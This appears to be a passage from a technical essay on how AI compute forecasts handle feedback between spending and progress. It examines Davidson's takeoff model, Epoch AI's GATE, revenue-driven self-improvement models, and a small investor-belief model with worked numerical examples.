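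If both regimes are equally likely, the geometric mean is √(3.7 × 98), or about 19-fold, which neither regime produces. If the modeler replaced the two regimes with a bell curve of the same center and spread, half of her draws would fall between about 6-fold and 57-fold, where spending ends up in neither regime.

The median is also very sensitive to the odds. Median growth is 98-fold if the fast regime has a 51 percent chance and 3.7-fold if it has a 49 percent chance. Nobody can estimate the odds that precisely, so a single median isn't a useful summary.

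The two regimes are hard to see in the total because uncertainty about hardware and algorithms fills the gap between them, so the distribution looks like one broad hump with a nearly flat top. If the modeler picks the regime by coin toss in each run, the 90 percent range for the total is about ±1.52.

But choosing the regime by coin toss ignores the reason for having a threshold, which is that investors respond to progress. If the fast regime occurs whenever algorithmic progress exceeds its median, the range is about ±1.75 orders of magnitude. The 95th percentile rises from 33 to 56 times the middle value, even though the odds of each regime are the same. Giving a separate range and probability for each regime would be much more informative than giving a combined range.

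### Telling the errors apart

When an outcome falls outside a forecast range, the forecaster has to work out whether she set the wrong range for one input or missed a link between inputs.

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were wrong about algorithms mainly because their range for algorithmic progress was too low, and correlating algorithms with spending wouldn't have corrected that. The improvement they expected comes to 3.7-fold over five years, compared with 243-fold in Epoch AI's data. The difference is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or three standard deviations of the algorithms input in the example. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's source measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, and measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

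A forecaster could hide such a mistake by assuming feedback. With b at 0.3, her range of ±1.89 orders of magnitude would be just wide enough to include a miss of 1.8, but her next forecast would still start from the wrong rate of algorithmic progress.

The essay also notes that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one. A missing link between inputs would tend to produce that pattern, but luck could too. If there were three smaller errors, each equally likely to go either way, all three would match the large one an eighth of the time.

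A forecaster would look for a missing link between spending and algorithms by comparing past surprises in each. The modern deep-learning era began around 2010, so it contains only three full, non-overlapping five-year periods, far too few to estimate a correlation. Shorter periods provide more data points but may miss a response that takes two years to develop.

A modeler who does add feedback can count it twice. Suppose she took the standard deviation of 0.5 for spending from past records. Past spending already included whatever response there was to past progress, so she has to remove that response before adding a feedback loop. With b at 0.3, the part of spending that doesn't respond to progress has a standard deviation of only about 0.29. The total is then

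√(0.29² + 0.2² + 0.6²) / 0.7 ≈ 1.00,

which gives a range of ±1.64. If she instead keeps the 0.5 and adds the loop on top, she gets ±1.89, and the 95th percentile rises from about 44 to 78 times the median.

The corrected range is almost the same as the one with a correlation of 0.6, because feedback makes the inputs correlated. Here it produces a correlation of about 0.5 between spending and algorithms and a weaker one between spending and hardware. A modeler who measured a correlation of 0.6 in past data and then added feedback with b at 0.3 would get a range of ±2.36 orders of magnitude, with the top about 230 times the median. If feedback had caused the correlation, she would be counting its effect twice.

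Davidson avoided a similar mistake in the longer *Takeoff speeds report* that his summary accompanies. He guessed that world spending on computing, for AI and other uses, would grow about 22 percent a year after investors woke up to AI's potential. His model calculates the growth of the world economy separately, starting from about 3 percent, so he entered only the remaining 19 percent, as growth in computing's share of the economy. Entering 22 percent would have counted ordinary economic growth twice. If AI raises economic growth to 5 percent, spending on computing then grows 24 percent.

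### Correlations in Davidson's Monte Carlo run

Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The answer depends partly on how much more effective compute the later system needs, which he calls the effective FLOP gap. His best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from about 1 to 8 plausible.

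Davidson did not treat the gap as independent of the compute needed for full automation, because a low requirement rules out a large gap. If full automation needs only 3 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap can't be 5 orders of magnitude. He reports that this dependence lowered the median gap in the Monte Carlo run to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median transition to about four years, compared with five years when every input was at his best guess. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowered the median transition to about three years.

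In the bell-curve example, a correlation widened the range without moving the median. Here, a dependence moved the median because it excluded combinations on only one side. So even forecasters who care only about the central estimate can't safely ignore dependence.

Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* treats the aggressive, best-guess and conservative values of each input as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, and its code lets users change the rank correlations between inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes 10,000 draws. The model calculates the loop from AI progress to spending within each run, so the loop doesn't need a correlation between inputs.

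### Why moving one input at a time misses the loop

Modelers often look for the most important inputs by moving one at a time from a low to a high value while keeping the rest at their best guesses. In the five-year example, raising spending alone from its median to its 95th percentile increases the total by 0.82 orders of magnitude. The same change adds 0.33 for hardware and 0.99 for algorithms. These results are the same whether the correlation between spending and algorithms is 0 or 0.6, because the modeler never moves the two together.

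The method also understates the importance of algorithms if the model leaves out feedback, because it holds spending fixed while algorithms improve. With b at 0.3, spending would respond, and the same improvement in algorithms would raise the total by 1.41.

Including b as an input doesn't solve the problem. With every other input at its median, there is no surprise for spending to respond to, so changing b from −0.3 to 0.3 leaves the total unchanged and b appears not to matter. In a full Monte Carlo run, the same change widens the range from ±1.02 to ±1.89.

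Davidson's sensitivity analysis also changed one input at a time, and Epoch AI called it "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that the results could be misleading if an input's effect depended on the values of the others. The reviewer asked Davidson to average each input's effect over the possible values of the rest, and to test inputs in pairs. The objection is sound, but it matters less for feedback in Davidson's model than it would if spending were fixed, because spending in his model responds even when the analyst changes only one input.

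The same reviewer gave an example of how inputs can interact. Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, outperform an older type called LSTMs by a margin that grows with training compute. The reviewer calculated that the advantage would be about 150 times larger at 10^36 FLOP than at 10^24. The exact figure is unreliable because it extends a trend over twelve orders of magnitude. But if the pattern holds at all, higher spending makes better algorithms more valuable, and an analyst who tests algorithms only at today's level of compute will underestimate their value.

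The reviewer also suggested calculating each input's correlation with the result across all the Monte Carlo runs. This accounts for inputs that move together but doesn't separate their effects. In the five-year example, the correlation between spending and total growth is 0.62 with independent draws. It rises to 0.86 when spending and algorithms have a correlation of 0.6, partly because runs with high spending also tend to have better algorithms.

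A more direct way to measure a loop is to run the model with and without it. Davidson re-ran his scenarios without the effects of AI automation on research and the economy. In the central scenario, the transition from 20 percent to full automation took 14 years instead of 5. Because he removed both effects at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the nine-year difference came from higher spending.

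## Models in which spending responds to AI progress

Davidson's model calculates spending inside each run, but with a simple rule that he chose himself. Other modelers have replaced the rule with an investor who plans ahead or a company that spends what it earns. Each design needs a trigger for spending, a limit on it, and data to set its parameters.

### Davidson's wake-up threshold

In Davidson's 2023 model, investment speeds up once AI can readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. This wake-up threshold represents the point at which governments, technology companies and militaries realize what AI could be worth. Davidson's summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, equates automating 6 percent of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion of economic value a year. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he wrote that impressive demonstrations would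 probably alert investors to AI's value well before AI produced tens of trillions of dollars a year. The model does not include demonstrations, so the threshold stands in for their effect.

Davidson guessed that after wake-up, spending on the largest training run would at first grow about 97 percent a year. He used continuous growth rates, so spending would multiply by about 2.6 each year. The 97 percent is the sum of his rates for growth in the world's stock of chips (22 percent a year) and in the share of those chips that developers use for the largest run (75 percent a year).

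Davidson thought that chip production would limit the growth of computing after wake-up, since investors would be willing to pay for more chips than factories could make. He estimated its growth from loosely comparable cases:

| Comparison | Observed growth a year | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
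| Chip factories, if their number doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

The midpoints of his ranges average about 22 percent. He described his investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The model also limits the largest run to 10 percent of the computing the world could do in a year, equivalent to using 30 percent of the world's chips for four months. Total spending on computing is limited to 10 percent of world output. If the largest run starts at 1 percent of world computing, its share reaches the limit after about three years of 75 percent growth. The run can then grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, which ends the burst of spending that wake-up produces.

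In his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson noted that spending on the largest training runs had grown about 0.5 orders of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year over the previous decade. He expected growth to slow to about 0.3 orders of magnitude (twofold) a year during the transition from 20 percent to full automation, because investors, though more eager than before, would be running out of chips and money.

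The 6 percent threshold seems too high to explain the boom. Capex accelerated in 2023, the year after OpenAI brought in $28 million. Even in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year, or 3.5 percent of $3 trillion. Revenue understates what AI could readily do, so this comparison doesn't show that AI was below the threshold in 2026. But the systems of 2023 were almost certainly below it, and investors were already spending faster that year.

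The date of wake-up also depends on the assumed gap in effective compute between 20 percent and full automation, which should not affect it. The program calculates the effective compute needed for 6 percent automation from this gap and the requirement for full automation. A critic who read the code found that widening the gap also spreads out the requirements below 20 percent.

With Davidson's best guesses, and assuming the algorithms of 2020, full automation needs 10^36 FLOP, 20 percent automation needs 10^32 and 5 percent needs about 10^30.6. Suppose a modeler decides that the hardest tasks are harder than she thought, so she raises the requirement for full automation to 10^39 and leaves the one for 20 percent at 10^32. The program then lowers the requirement for 5 percent to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of what it was. As a result, the investment boom in her forecast starts about 2.5 years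 earlier, even though she has learned nothing new about the easy tasks.

The flaw is easy to fix. When the critic rewrote the code so that each requirement below 20 percent was a fixed fraction of the requirement for 20 percent, the wake-up date stopped moving. The flaw also shows that a modeler should set the threshold directly and test it by itself, because a 2.5-year error in the start of a boom changes all the later results.

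Davidson has acknowledged a deeper weakness, that he didn't model companies' incentives to invest. Companies in the model don't compare the cost of a training run with what it might earn. He noted that if AI companies captured little of the value they created, they might be unable to pay for runs much larger than $5 billion, even after many investors had woken up. The rule also works in only one direction, since investors who have woken up never become disappointed.

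### An investor with perfect foresight

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has no threshold. It is a model of the whole economy, with three linked modules:

- The AI development module converts investment in chips, data centers and research into effective compute.
- The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform and the amount of work it does on them.
- The macroeconomic module combines AI, human labor and other capital to produce output, some of which goes back into AI.

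In the model, an imaginary social planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in AI or other capital. The planner tries to maximize the total value of present and future consumption, with future consumption counting for less. A dollar spent on chips today means a dollar less of consumption today and more output later. The planner keeps investing until the last dollar brings only a dollar's worth of future consumption, after discounting. Expanding quickly costs extra, so the planner spreads a large buildup over several years.

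In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows from the start how much compute it will take to automate each task. Spending can rise years before AI earns anything, because the planner is responding to systems that don't exist yet. An economist who tried to measure the feedback strength b by comparing spending with past progress might therefore find little response, even though expected progress determined all the spending on AI.

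The planner's spending is a recommendation, and there is a good reason to expect it to be much higher than what companies spend. The planner counts every benefit to society, while a company counts only its own revenue. To illustrate, suppose the value of AI grows with the square root of investment:

value = c × √investment.

The planner invests until one more dollar adds one dollar of value, which happens at c²/4. A company that captures a fifth of the value stops at (0.2c)²/4, or 4 percent as much. If companies spent $500 billion, roughly Epoch AI's count for 2025, a planner with the same beliefs would spend $12.5 trillion. So even a gap this large between recommended and actual spending wouldn't show that investors doubted AI.

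Users of GATE can account for part of this problem with an optional extension that gives the planner a "myopic" view of research, so that it ignores some of the benefits to society. The user sets how much the planner ignores. A modeler could therefore choose the value that matches actual research spending, so a match wouldn't be evidence that the model was right.

In another extension, which is closer to how investors behave, the planner is uncertain how much compute automation requires and revises its beliefs as results arrive. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to discourage investment and so make growth slower than under perfect foresight. In this extension, a successful early demonstration can raise spending and a failed one can reduce it.

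Epoch AI's model assumes perfect foresight, so it leaves out surprises and the overbuilding they can cause. Its assumption of a single planner leaves out more, including companies that need loans from doubtful banks, match rivals' budgets out of fear, or wait to see what other investors will do. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how companies compete, which is sensible for studying what AI could do to the economy. But competition and finance are too important to leave out when forecasting next year's data-center budgets.

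### Models that include revenue

In its 2026 updates, AI Futures Project added revenue to its model to estimate how much effective compute the full automation of coding requires. The model still treats compute growth as a projected trend. Higher revenue can therefore indicate that AI is closer to automating coding, but it doesn't fund more compute in the model.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, present a series of models, some with fixed compute and one in which it responds. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, because better AI was speeding up AI research. Their baseline holds compute fixed, and so does their calibration. In the calibration, progress accelerates by itself if

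return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and put its response to algorithms at 6.5. Each additional point on the index would then have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is only 9 percent a point, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, which measures AI capabilities, and in a note for METR (2026) they called the calibration very loose and a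 first draft.

The paper also includes a version in which compute responds to AI. Better AI raises income, and income pays for more compute and data. Income can mean the output of the whole economy, the revenue of one company, or the budget that a company gets from customers and investors. If the other loops are absent and money only buys training compute, progress accelerates when

response of income to capability × response of capability to compute > 1.

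Cunningham and colleagues didn't calibrate this version, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. But their figures and Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If the 16-point gain caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 18 percent, or 0.165 in natural log terms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability responds to compute as it does to algorithms, so the strength of the revenue loop is 0.165 × 6.5, or about 1.07. By the same method, the research loop in their calibration has a strength of about 0.6.

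The figure of 1.07 is almost certainly too high. Customers were still learning to use older systems, and Anthropic probably took some sales from rivals. If all companies bought more chips at once, chip prices would rise. If budgets rise in proportion to revenue, the figure is also an estimate of b, and a b above 1 is hard to reconcile with the steady growth of training compute since 2018. But if better models caused even half of the revenue growth, the revenue loop would be nearly as strong as the research loop, and the two together would slightly exceed 1. The paper's conclusion that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends partly on holding compute fixed.

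Revenue alone would also have predicted past budgets poorly. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that investors finance most of the laboratories' spending based on their expectations, and they ask for data on how the cost of raising money changes when AI improves. Such data would measure b more directly than anything in the public record.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) combines financial and physical limits in one theoretical model. Companies add to their capital by reinvesting a share of their profits, while depreciation and running costs reduce it. They buy compute and electricity at prices that rise with their demand. The model can therefore show growth slowing because power has become expensive, which a model based only on revenue can't. Like the revenue models, it has no equation for what investors believe.

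### A minimal model with beliefs

A small model can combine beliefs, finance and supply in four equations. Let E be the annual revenue that the latest AI systems suggest the industry could earn, and B the revenue investors believe it will earn. Each year, investors move part of the way toward the new evidence:

B(t) = B(t−1) + α × [E(t) − B(t−1)].

If α is 0.5, they close half of the gap each year. D is the amount that companies want to spend on AI compute. To keep the example simple, they want to spend one dollar for each dollar of expected revenue. Plans and construction take time, so D follows B with a lag:

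D(t) = D(t−1) + λ × [B(t) − D(t−1)].

Actual spending, S, is the least of desired spending, the money available (M) and the chips and power that suppliers can deliver (Q):

S(t) = the least of D(t), M(t) and Q(t).

Spending then affects the next year's evidence:

E(t+1) = E(t) × 1.3 × √(S(t) / S(t−1)).

Here better algorithms and cheaper chips raise E by 30 percent a year at constant spending, and doubling spending raises it by another 41 percent.

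Suppose E, B, D and S all start at $100 billion, and α and λ are both 0.5. Available money is $200 billion in year 1 and grows 25 percent a year. Suppliers can deliver up to 60 percent more than they delivered the year before. In year 1, a surprising demonstration raises E to $300 billion. Amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Evidence | Belief | Desired spending | Money | Supply | Actual spending |
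|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 160 | 150 |
| 2 | 478 | 339 | 244 | 250 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 785 | 562 | 403 | 313 | 384 | 313 |
| 4 | 1,165 | 864 | 633 | 391 | 500 | 391 |

In year 1, total spending is what companies want to spend. In year 2 suppliers can't quite meet that demand, and from year 3 the companies' available money limits spending. Without the demonstration, E would rise to only $130 billion in year 1 and spending would reach $220 billion in year 4, so the demonstration raises year 4 spending by 77 percent.

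A demonstration twice as impressive would have made almost no further difference, because once money is the limit, more optimistic beliefs don't increase spending. If E had jumped to $600 billion in year 1, spending would have been 160, 250, 313 and 391.

The same equations can include a published forecast. If the forecast puts the industry's revenue at P and investors give it a weight of κ, B(t) gains the term

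κ × [P(t) − B(t−1)].

With κ at 0.2, a forecast of $180 billion in year 1 adds $16 billion to what investors believe and $8 billion to spending. Each extra dollar in the forecast adds 10 cents of spending, so the publication effect k is 0.1. In years 3 and 4, k is zero because companies already want to spend more money than they have. In those years, k would be positive if lenders also read the forecast and offered more money. So k can change from year to year even if people's trust in forecasters doesn't.

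None of the published models discussed here has a term for the effect of its own publication. In Davidson's model, investors respond to automation. In GATE, a planner either knows the future or learns from results, and in Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, income responds to capability. The omission is probably harmless in a technical paper that few people who set budgets use, but it would be harder to defend in a spending forecast that a large developer presented to its investors.

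The minimal model couldn't properly represent DeepSeek's R1, because a cheaper system can raise expected revenue while reducing the number of chips needed to earn it. The model also omits rivalry between companies and safety incidents that lead developers to pause.

### Testing it on 2018–2026

A modeler could test these equations by fitting them to data from 2018 to 2022 and then predicting 2023 to 2026. Company accounts provide capex and operating cash flow, and chipmakers' sales give some idea of supply. Evidence is the hardest quantity to measure. She could combine AI revenue and test scores, but she would have to choose the formula before looking at the later spending, because otherwise she could adjust it until the model appeared to predict the boom.

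The model also predicts which limit matters in each year, and these predictions can be checked separately. When supply is the limit, chip prices and waiting times should rise. When money is the limit, companies should be borrowing heavily or selling shares. When neither is, companies should have spare cash and suppliers should have spare capacity. The public record suggests that the large technology companies could have afforded more AI spending before 2023. Since then, late deliveries have held back Microsoft, and in 2026 capital spending has begun to outgrow the companies' cash flow.

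The model is useful only if it predicts spending better than a simple trend does. Extending the 2020 to 2022 growth in the five large technology companies' capex gives $396 billion for 2026, about half of the $801 billion the companies forecast.

A forecaster who updated the trend every year would have done much better. If she had assumed that 2025's 69 percent growth would repeat in 2026, she would have predicted $703 billion, 12 percent below the companies' own forecast. The minimal model could therefore improve on a trend mainly around 2023, when growth changed, and one turning point is a weak test of the model.

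### Scenarios and conditional forecasts

A forecaster can avoid modeling investors altogether by giving a separate forecast for each of several named spending scenarios. Suppose a dollar buys 1.38 times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Over four years, the largest training run would grow as follows:

| Scenario | Spending growth a year | Spending after four years | Effective compute after four years |
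|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 2.4-fold | 33 times | About 9,700 times |
| Lenders pull back | 1.3-fold | 2.9 times | About 840 times |
| Government caps spending | None | Unchanged | About 290 times |

Readers can see how much of the result depends on spending, and those who disagree with the assumptions about investors can choose a different row. The forecaster can also assign a probability to each scenario and revise it as news arrives.

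But the table assumes that algorithms improve equally fast in every scenario, which is probably wrong. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many recent improvements in algorithms work best in very large training runs. In an extreme version of this effect, capability depends on compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. If a cap then held compute constant, better algorithms would eventually stop helping. Laboratories with less money would also run fewer experiments. The figures in the last two rows are therefore probably too high, and a careful forecaster would give each scenario its own rate of algorithmic progress.

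A conditional forecast is more specific. It might state what AI will be able to do by 2030 if no government limits training runs, or if the largest companies can't borrow more than they did in 2026. Such a forecast partly avoids the problem of reflexivity, because persuading investors to spend more may change which condition holds but not what AI can do under each condition. A scaling law is a conditional forecast.

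The condition in a conditional forecast should specify why spending changes. "If spending falls by half" could mean that a government restricted training or that the latest systems were disappointing. Spending would be the same in both cases, but expected progress would be much lower in the second, because weak systems caused the cut. A condition based on a law or a limit on borrowing avoids this ambiguity. Readers who want to know what will happen still need a probability for the condition, and that probability may depend on published forecasts.

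### Whether the added structure is worthwhile

The best argument against modeling investors is that we can't determine how they behave from one history. In the minimal model's example, α and λ were both 0.5, so investors took time to change their minds and companies took time to act. If investors instead believe new evidence at once (α = 1) but companies act more slowly (λ = 0.25), spending in the four years is 150, 232, 313 and 391, compared with 150, 240, 313 and 391 before. The only difference, 3 percent in year 2, is smaller than the differences between published counts of capex.

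The two versions can still give opposite forecasts. Suppose AI disappoints in year 5, so that E falls to $300 billion and stays there, while available money keeps growing 25 percent a year. Both versions have spending of $488 billion in year 5, because companies are still catching up with earlier plans. In year 6, spending rises to $524 billion in the version with slow-changing beliefs and falls to $450 billion in the other. A forecaster could not tell from the first five years which to expect.

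The model has at least seven numbers to estimate, and the years from 2018 to 2026 provide only nine annual observations. Quarterly accounts provide four times as many, but companies plan their budgets over longer periods, so neighboring quarters contain much of the same information. When money or supply determines total spending, that year's data provide almost no information about α. The years before 2023 are more informative about beliefs, but the sums were small and the investors were mostly different from those who came later.

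Simple trends have also done well against human forecasters, as the 2022 tournament showed, and they have few numbers a modeler can adjust to get the answer she wants. Training compute has grown fairly steadily since 2018, so a trend is still the natural first choice for forecasting it.

The main reply is that extrapolating a trend also assumes that investors will keep behaving as they did while the forecaster was collecting data. Nobody can estimate from past growth alone what would happen if lenders withdrew or a government capped training runs. With a model that includes explicit limits, a forecaster can make at least a rough estimate and see which facts it depends on. In the example, someone forecasting year 5 would learn more from the companies' credit terms than from another survey of investors' beliefs.

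This reply justifies using a small model with wide ranges, but not presenting the best-fitting version as a precise forecast. A modeler can keep every combination of α and λ that fits the record reasonably well and publish the full range of their results next to the trend. She can be fairly confident in results that are similar across combinations, as in year 5, even though she doesn't know how investors form beliefs. When the results differ, as in year 6, she can name the evidence that would distinguish between the combinations, such as how quickly companies canceled orders after an earlier disappointment.
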